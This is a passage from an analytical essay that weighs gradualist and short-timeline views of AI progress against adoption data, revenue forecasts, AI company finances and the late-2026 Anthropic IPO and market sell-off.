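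Their main precedent for slow diffusion is electricity. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory around the production line, which they could do because electric power could be sent anywhere in the building. That took about 40 years and changed how owners hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganization lasting decades. He thinks it has not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

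Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI can't easily shorten this process, because much of what an organization knows is unwritten. AI has to learn it on the job, one organization at a time, and firms are often unwilling to share their data. Learning is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because they could only let the cars practise in conditions the cars could already handle safely.

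Caution can also be justified. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Surveys show that many more people have tried AI than rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study from August 2024 that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Two years later, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it every day. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) showed that about a quarter of US businesses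 used AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so they don't form a single trend. But they suggest that many people use AI, few rely on it heavily, and adoption varies greatly between industries.

But a survey that counts AI users can miss how much they use it. A firm whose programmers run AI agents all day counts the same as one that uses a chatbot for its newsletter. Schubert therefore prefers revenue as evidence in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026). He argues that people who pay for AI and use it daily are unlikely to be wrong about its value, and that anyone who expects progress to take many decades has to explain why revenue growth would slow dramatically. A commenter replied that useful but limited products could produce the same growth. Schubert's argument works well against people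 who think AI is mostly hype, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. Spending could grow quickly for years in software and a few other fields while most workplaces changed little.

A more serious objection is that the comparison with electricity may not hold. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor because a motor can't learn how a factory works. If AI could learn a job as a new employee does, a firm could use it without first reorganizing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such an AI would invalidate their framework, but they doubt that anyone can create it in a laboratory, because they think it would need long experience of real workplaces. The dispute is therefore about whether AI can acquire general competence before firms have widely adopted it.

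### The tasks that remain

Economists call two tasks complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. The limit on a researcher who codes for half the week applies to any job made up of such tasks. A consultant who spends four hours on analysis and four hours talking to the client for each report can produce one report a day. If AI did the analysis instantly and at no cost, the consultant could produce at most two, double the previous output.

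More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

| Share of the work automated | Automated part is ten times as fast | Automated part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 100x |
| 100% | 10x | no limit |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. When automation makes one kind of work very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and work that improves more slowly makes up more of the economy. At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating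 research alone would do much less for growth than automating ordinary jobs across the economy. They still expect growth to speed up greatly once AI can do most jobs.

The calculation assumes that every report needs the same amount of each task. If clients would accept more analysis and fewer meetings, the gain would be larger. The table also shows that the bottleneck keeps change gradual only if people keep some essential tasks. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% lifts the limit from 2x to 10x, and raising it to 99% lifts the limit to 100x. If AI took over tasks at a steady pace, output would rise slowly for a long time and then very quickly as AI took over the last tasks.

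Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, much of it specifying what AI should do and checking that it did. They also think superhuman ability would add little in many fields, because chance limits how well anyone can do. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events. This is one of their few claims about ability that a contest could directly test.

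### Research inside AI companies

AI research may escape most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company that trains a better model can use it on its own code the same day, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. Its staff know the model better than anyone, and much of their work is already in the form of software. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the leading American companies had already begun to automate much of their research and engineering, and that this would happen almost entirely out of public view. If so, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not slow the feedback loop.

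In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from its use, so the speed of research matters less than it seems. This doesn't address whether AI's abilities will rise abruptly, though it may be right about the wider economy. On the question of abilities, they argued that more research doesn't reliably produce more progress. They cited Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI agents that produce thousands of similar papers could make this worse.

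In September 2026, Narayanan applied the bottleneck argument to an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research was automated. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need programmers. He expects the same in research. Once people understand work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI. They still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, so even automating every task would bring no sudden change.

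The speedup at Anthropic so far doesn't refute Narayanan. The AI Futures Project credited AI with making progress there about 1.7 times as fast. By the consultant's arithmetic, that requires only about 41% of the work to become instant and free, so people could still be doing more than half of it. The real share would have to be higher, since computing power also limits progress. But Narayanan's precedent is weaker than it looks, because software teams sell to customers who have to learn each new feature, while an AI company is its own customer and can use every improvement at once. The pace of change also depends on how long AI remains unable to do the work between tasks, and the software industry's experience is no guide to that.

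### Common ground and later statements

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The central concept in the statement is strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. The writers agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point. They apply the bottleneck argument to AI research too. When AI automates one part of the research process, another part will limit the pace, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, nothing about the situation would be normal.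 Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years.

Both sides also agreed that test scores would do little to resolve their disagreement. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They differed over how much one can infer from a high score about AI's ability to do real work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would be more likely if AI became able to improve itself.

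They have since taken that possibility more seriously. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the normal-technology framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement intervenes, though he wasn't very worried about one. On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement, among other things. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes.

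Their doubts about self-improvement rest partly on their own experiment, in which AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as early evidence from two case studies. Most other tests of AI research use tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced fastest. STABL plans to repeat the experiment as models improve, and papers that passed review would count against its founders' view.

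Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as problems to solve. If AI finds drugs faster than hospitals can test them, they want to know how to speed up the trials. This is sensible policy, but it makes their forecast less certain, because a bottleneck people can remove may not last for decades.

One part of the joint statement is out of date. In November 2025, all the signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would still look much the same early that year. The *AI 2027* team agreed only narrowly, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026, their group thought AI of roughly that level could well arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have made no comparable change, so the two camps now disagree about the next two years as well as the next few decades.

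## From views about AI progress to revenue forecasts

The two camps' views of the next two years imply different forecasts of customer spending on AI. If AI soon does most of the work of a programmer or an analyst, companies should pay a great deal for it and spend more as it takes over more tasks. If firms need decades to reorganize around AI, spending should grow quickly among early users and then slow. To get a revenue figure from either view, a forecaster has to assume how AI's abilities or adoption lead to sales.

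### A formula linking ability to revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project spelled out such an assumption as one of its three methods for dating the Automated Coder. The group compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the annualized revenue of the leading developer of AI models, a category that excludes chip makers such as Nvidia. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If revenue is R₀ when the top score is E₀, then at a score of E it is

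R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15).

Each extra point raises revenue by about 17%. The top score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so the formula gives tenfold revenue growth every year. Anthropic's revenue had grown at about that rate for several years.

The group tied revenue to ability, not just to the date, so that the forecast would change with the pace of progress. Ability and revenue would both grow more slowly if companies built data centers more slowly, and faster if AI sped up its own development. As an example of how much the pace has changed in the past, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

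| Yearly gain in ECI points | Revenue growth if 15 points bring a tenfold rise | Revenue growth if 15 points bring a sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (models without reasoning) | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 14 (top score since September 2024) | 8.6x | 5.3x |
| 15 (the group's August estimate) | 10x | 6x |
| 29 (Anthropic, in METR's study) | 86x | 32x |

The right-hand column is closer to what the group believed. The group expected tenfold growth to slow soon and used its judgment to choose a median of 5–7x a year. Revenue also depends on how many of its chips a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin on serving them. Even if neither changed, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI.

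The last row suggests this second doubt is justified. Growth of 86x would take a company from $65 billion to more than $5 trillion in a year. A relationship fitted when scores were rising by 15 points a year probably can't hold when they rise by 29.

### The revenue of an Automated Coder

To get a date from the formula, the group also had to guess the leading company's revenue when it had just built an Automated Coder. They couldn't calculate this from past data. A forecaster might start from what companies pay programmers, but the AI would probably cost less than the people it replaced and would also do other kinds of work.

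The table below shows how much the guess matters. It starts from annualized revenue of $65 billion, which Anthropic had passed by the end of July 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026). The three thresholds are illustrative.

| Revenue at the Automated Coder | Arrival if revenue grows 5x a year | Arrival if revenue grows 7x a year |
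|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | November 2027 | August 2027 |
| $1 trillion | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| $5 trillion | April 2029 | October 2028 |

At these growth rates, guessing a threshold ten times too high or too low moves the date by only 14 to 17 months. If revenue doubled each year, the same error would move it by more than three years, so the method depends heavily on growth staying fast. The AI Futures Project gave more weight to coding uplift than to revenue, partly because the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate.

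### Forecasts that flatten

A gradualist would start with the customers. New products often spread along an S-curve, on which sales grow exponentially at first and then level off as the remaining buyers become harder to win. The standard equation is

R(t) = K / (1 + ((K − R₀)/R₀) × e^(−rt)),

where K is the ceiling, the most that customers will ever spend in a year, and r is the growth rate when revenue is still tiny. At any moment revenue grows at the rate r × (1 − R/K). A company that has reached a tenth of its ceiling has therefore slowed by only a tenth.

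The ceiling depends on what AI will be able to do and how widely firms will use it. A commenter on Schubert's essay put the combined annual revenue of the leading companies in earlier waves, such as the internet and smartphones, at about $1 trillion. Anthropic values the knowledge work that people did worldwide in 2025 at $40 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Customers are unlikely to pay as much for AI as the work is worth, so the ceiling would be lower even if AI could do all of it. The next table starts at $65 billion with r set to fivefold growth a year.

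| Years later | No ceiling | Ceiling of $40 trillion | Ceiling of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $325 billion | $323 billion | $258 billion |
| 2 | $1.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $635 billion |
| 3 | $8.1 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $897 billion |

After one year, even the $1 trillion ceiling has lowered revenue by only about a fifth, which is well within the usual error of these forecasts. The curves separate clearly in the second year. A year or two of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will be as big as the internet or forty times bigger.

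Some analysts assume that growth slows as a company gets larger, without setting a ceiling. Another comment under Schubert's essay quotes a late-2025 projection for OpenAI based on data from fast-growing software firms. Each time such a firm doubles its revenue, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half. The forecaster admitted to "flying blind", because the data covered firms with revenue above $50 million and no software company of OpenAI's size had ever grown as fast.

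For 2026, the forecast from that rule was slightly too high for OpenAI and much too low for Anthropic. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion during 2025, and Anthropic's from about $0.9 billion to $9 billion. If growth stays constant within each doubling and then falls by a third to a half, OpenAI should reach $56–60 billion by the end of 2026 and Anthropic $51–62 billion. OpenAI was at $50 billion at the end of November, a little below that path. Anthropic had passed the top of its range by July.

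### How earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027* included revenue figures for the leading AI company, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a figure for mid-2026 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey that asked people to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and came third in that survey, published another prediction on her blog Planned Obsolescence. The companies also had their own targets, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025) and Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) reported.

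| Forecast of annualized revenue | Predicted | Outcome or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | over $65 billion by the end of July |
| AI Digest survey: three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra: three companies, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
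| Cotra: three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | about $118 billion, without xAI |
| Aschenbrenner: mid-2026 | $100 billion | $47 billion in May, over $65 billion by the end of July (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic's own goal for 2026 | $20–26 billion | over $65 billion by the end of July |
| OpenAI's own projection, end of 2026 | at least $70 billion | $50 billion at the end of November |

*AI 2027* did well on revenue, although the leading company changed from OpenAI to Anthropic along the way. This supports the scenario less than it seems to, because revenue can match a scenario for reasons that have little to do with its mechanism. In *AI 2027*, AI's speedup of research causes everything that follows, and at the end of 2025 that speedup was well behind schedule.

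Half of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents predicted most benchmark scores fairly well, but their median revenue forecast was only about half of the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a baseline of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8x.

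Epoch AI took this as a possible sign that AI is an even bigger deal than these forecasters thought. It certainly counts against the idea that AI is improving on tests without becoming more useful. But the forecasters had guessed that revenue would double or triple each year mostly by extending earlier trends, so the miss is better evidence about those trends than about their view of AI.

Cotra made nearly the same mistake for 2025 and raised her growth estimate for 2026. Her median forecast was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. In the same post, she predicted that the top ECI score would rise by 15 points, from 154 to 169. By the AI Futures Project's formula, that rise would mean tenfold revenue growth, so two forecasters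 who agree about AI ability can still differ almost threefold about revenue.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times the actual figure, depending on the month chosen. Because the industry is growing so quickly, that means the forecast was off by only months. At Anthropic's latest quarterly growth rate, it would take a little over three months to go from $65 billion to $100 billion.

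The companies' own forecasts were just as far off. In October 2025, Anthropic's base case for 2026 was $20 billion and its best case was $26 billion. In early October 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which required 40% growth in three months, but its revenue did not grow in the next two months. Neither company had a reliable forecast of its own sales even a few months ahead, so one good or bad revenue forecast by an outsider is weak evidence of how well that person understands AI.

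### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing gave investors quarterly accounts in place of leaked run rates. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Annualized, third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, which is consistent with the $65 billion run rate reported for July.

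Growth over the quarter was 47%, down from 144% in the quarter before. Compounded over four quarters, 47% gives

1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7,

or 4.7x a year. That is just below the 5–7x that the AI Futures Project had chosen in August. The previous quarter's pace would have been about 35x a year, which no company could sustain for long. If growth stayed at 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $200 billion over the next four quarters, as Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculated. Digitec thought a further slowdown more likely, in part because Anthropic can only sell as much as its computing power allows.

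Investors seem to agree. In the autumn, people familiar with the company's finances expected its annualized revenue to exceed $100 billion by the end of the year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors have since cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion.

OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put its annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. Sales had surged after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2, got a mixed reception.

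Forecasts that extrapolate from a few months of revenue can be too high or too low. In May, a commenter on Schubert's essay noted that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter and would reach about $800 billion if it kept that pace for the rest of the year. The commenter called such a projection stupid, and the actual figure will probably be about a tenth of that. OpenAI's two flat months are likewise a poor basis for forecasting 2027 revenue.

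### What companies count as revenue

In late September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. Two weeks later, the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes most of the difference to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon. OpenAI's usual figure leaves those sales out.

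When a company sells through a partner, its gross revenue is everything the customer pays, and its net revenue leaves out the partner's share. Suppose a customer spends $100 on an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $16. The AI company can record either $100 of revenue and a $16 cost or just $84 of revenue, and its profit is the same.

Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If that share hasn't changed, net accounting would lower its revenue by only about 8%, from $68 billion a year to about $62 billion. Gross accounting would change OpenAI's revenue much more, raising it from $50 billion to nearly $70 billion. In September, the two companies were therefore about level on gross figures, but Anthropic was clearly ahead on net figures. A forecast about "the leading company" can thus depend on accounting as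 much as on AI, though Anthropic exceeds *AI 2027*'s $55 billion on either measure.

Annualized revenue has problems of its own. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, rather than by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. In a fast-growing company, any annualized figure will also be far above what customers have actually paid. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of its annualized revenue. Cotra had misread the AI Digest question as asking about total revenue for 2025, and that total turned out close to her $17 billion forecast. She thought this was luck, because she had reached her forecast by multiplying the annualized baseline.

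### Why revenue and ability can move apart

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47% in the same quarter in which METR was finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to the AI Futures Project's formula, a gain of 15 points a year should raise revenue by 78% each quarter, and a gain of 29 points a year should triple it each quarter.

One quarter is a short time, though. Subtracting the later quarters from the nine-month total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. From then to the third quarter, revenue grew 3.6-fold, or about 13-fold a year, which is faster than the formula's tenfold growth. This rise falls within the period in which METR found the acceleration. The data fit a surge followed by a pause at least as well as a lasting change in which sales no longer track ability.

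There are also good reasons to expect a gap between AI progress and revenue. METR's scores included models that Anthropic had not released, and a model earns nothing until customers can use it. A company that believed in the feedback loop might keep its best model for its own research, or move chips from serving customers to running experiments. Either choice could speed up progress while holding revenue down. Weak sales would then be compatible with the short-timeline view, and might even result from the process it describes.

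Competition has a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that ability could rise without limit while rivals with nearly equal models forced prices down. OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut prices on some models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. If a company halves its price and sells twice as much AI, its revenue doesn't change.

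Revenue can also rise without a matching gain in ability. OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 and, at the latest rate, earns $3 billion a year from them. Another reader of the August post objected that a company can sell more of its existing products without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers. This seems right for any single year but is less convincing over a long period, because a company whose revenue grows severalfold each year soon runs out of new customers for today's products.

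So revenue is better evidence about usefulness than about ability. It bears more directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption will be slow than on whether AI can automate its own research. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is compatible with slow adoption, since it is less than 0.2% of the $40 trillion the company estimates for knowledge work, and heavy use in software and a few other fields could account for all of it. Revenue of several trillion dollars within a few years would be very hard to reconcile with adoption that takes decades.

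### The investment boom objection

High revenue might also come from the investment boom itself. Investors give money to a startup, the startup spends much of it on AI models, and the AI company's rising sales attract more investment. In some deals a supplier finances its own customer, so part of the money comes back to the supplier as revenue. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post trusted the revenue method least, arguing that much of 2026's revenue came from trial projects and such financing. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objected more broadly that forecasters can't tell from a trend alone whether it will continue, so they also need to explain what is causing it.

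Schubert's point that daily users can judge AI's value answers part of this. He finds talk of a bubble in valuations and investment more convincing than talk of a bubble in consumption. An investor, unlike a user, may buy only because they expect to sell at a higher price later.

Anthropic's accounts partly support him. Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. If most of them had been running trials that failed, that figure would have fallen below 100%. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months also rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, and these customers included the ten largest American companies by revenue.

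But the revenue is also concentrated. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, which Anthropic did not name, provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. If the five largest are spending investors' money, a fall in investment could quickly remove a large part of Anthropic's revenue. If they pay out of their own profits, the objection is much weaker. Outsiders can't tell which from the published accounts, but a sharp fall in AI investment would show it, because purchases funded by the boom would shrink too.

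## From views about AI progress to investment forecasts

AI investment depends on what investors expect to earn later, so it can grow for years before there are any sales, or collapse while sales hold up. Suppose investors think a company has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth $40 trillion, Anthropic's figure for the world's knowledge work. That chance is worth $2 trillion to them even if the company has no customers. If bad news lowers their estimate to 2.5%, they will pay only $1 trillion, though sales haven't changed. Real investors would pay less, since the prize is years away and no company could keep all of it, but their valuations are just as sensitive to small changes in the odds.

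### Three predictions about spending

On the short-timeline view, spending should keep growing because the expected payoff is so large. A company that expects its rivals to automate their research within two years has a reason to buy chips before it has customers for them. Disappointing sales wouldn't stop it as long as investors were still willing to lend it money or buy its shares.

A gradualist who expects steady adoption would predict that companies build roughly what their customers need. Investment can still fall in that case, because new building depends on how much sales grow rather than their level. If every $1 of yearly sales requires $2.50 of data centers, a $200 billion rise in yearly sales requires $500 billion of building. If sales rise by only $100 billion the next year, new building falls by half, even though sales are still growing. Replacing old equipment would make the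 drop smaller.

Other gradualists expect a crash. AI chips last about five or six years, while factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity. If AI spreads at a similar pace, today's chips will be obsolete before most of the customers arrive. Investors could be right about AI's eventual importance and still lose their money, and they would then stop paying for more data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption doesn't by itself imply a crash, which also depends on how far companies build ahead of demand.

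### The investment figures in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives figures for the short-timeline prediction. In its scenario, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion during 2025, and the stock market rises 30% in 2026. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), projects worldwide spending on AI data centers of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

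| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $1 trillion | end of 2025 | $965 billion in May 2026, above $1 trillion in November (Anthropic) |
| Leading company worth $2.5 trillion | 2026 | $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, lower since (Anthropic) |
| AI data center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | over $1 trillion forecast for all AI investment |
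| Leading company's computing costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Yearly growth in the computing power of new AI chips | about 2.3x | about 2.5x |

Valuations have reached each milestone later than the scenario predicted. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, and it took six months to reach $500 billion instead of the predicted two months. The scenario predicted a $1 trillion valuation nine months after publication, but Anthropic took 13 months to come close.

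Spending, by contrast, is ahead of the scenario. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about the level Dean expected in 2027, though Goldman's category may be broader than his. Epoch AI reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023 but slightly above Dean's projection.

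In Dean's projection, the leading company's revenue overtakes its computing costs in 2026, at $45 billion against $40 billion, and is well ahead in 2027. But OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue for the year will almost certainly be less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing.

### Whether investors would pay

*AI 2027* said little about who would provide the money. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written soon after the scenario came out, called its treatment of finance vague and somewhat unrealistic. The writer doubted that investors would value a company at $1 trillion, and put half a trillion dollars a year into data centers, when its revenue was only $26 billion. The writer expected investors to demand profits in the next recession or bear market, forcing AI companies to move people and chips from research to products. Building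 a superhuman AI researcher would be especially hard to justify, because the project would earn nothing until it succeeded. The post sketched a future in which this shift came within 12 to 18 months.

The 18 months ended in about October 2026, and by then investors had funded much more than the writer had thought likely. Automated coding was both a step toward automated research and something customers wanted, whereas the post had treated coding agents and commercial products as competing uses of a company's effort. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The post did anticipate OpenAI's move into advertising.

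It also assumed that venture capitalists would have to provide the money. A reader replied that Google was profitable and shared the lead in AI, so research could continue inside such companies, or with government support, if startups ran out of funds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta later paid for much of the construction with earnings from their other businesses. But by the autumn of 2026 most of them were spending more than they earned, so it is again unclear who will pay, and the sums are now larger.

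### Spending and commitments in late 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from these four companies' accounts that they spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and considerably more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion. Not all of this spending is for AI. Their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest four quarters.

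PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and others. In their most recent quarter, the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations, while the others used savings or raised money. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from share sales, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026).

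The five have also promised to spend over $3 trillion, as Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases, some of which last 30 years. Such contracts make spending slow to fall, even after managers change their minds.

Most of Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the net loss at $104 billion and the charge at about $94.3 billion. The charge arises because some investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic shares, and the company has to record a loss when those shares rise in value. Its operating loss in the third quarter, which excludes this charge, was only about 3% of revenue.

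The company's commitments are a bigger risk. It has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. That amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of the rest extends to 2045, and paying it evenly would take about $45 billion a year. Anthropic has to plan its data centers years ahead, and it warns in its prospectus of "revenue expectations that may not be realized", as HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Aims to Raise Over US$60 Billion at US$1.5 Trillion Valuation* reports.

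OpenAI loses much more on its operations. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the company's revenue. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028, and to spend $85 billion more cash than it takes in that year, even after nearly doubling its sales.

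### The listing and the sell-off

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record for the largest stock offering, which SpaceX had set in June. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. On 25 November they fell as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

Press reports of the company's value make this fall look larger than it was. Gulf News put Anthropic at $1.75 trillion on the first day, and The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) put it just below $1 trillion six days later, though the share price had fallen by only 24%. The higher figure includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, and the lower one appears to leave them out. With them included, Anthropic was still worth about $1.3 trillion, roughly half of *AI 2027*'s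 figure for 2026.

OpenAI is still private. PitchBook's *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* gives its latest valuation as $852 billion. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June, and advisers reportedly told its managers that they could list in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to reach $1 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly refused to lower the target.

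The sell-off spread well beyond these two companies. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 index was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip makers had lost 43% since June. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell another 7% on 4 December, while investors asked whether AI sales could cover the cost of the data centers.

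So far, share prices have fallen, but spending and sales have not. Shares in Dell, which makes AI servers, dropped 5.7% in the November sell-off even though the company had just raised its revenue forecast for the third time in a year. Lower share prices can still reduce spending later, because they make it more expensive for companies to raise outside money.

### What it takes to recover the cost

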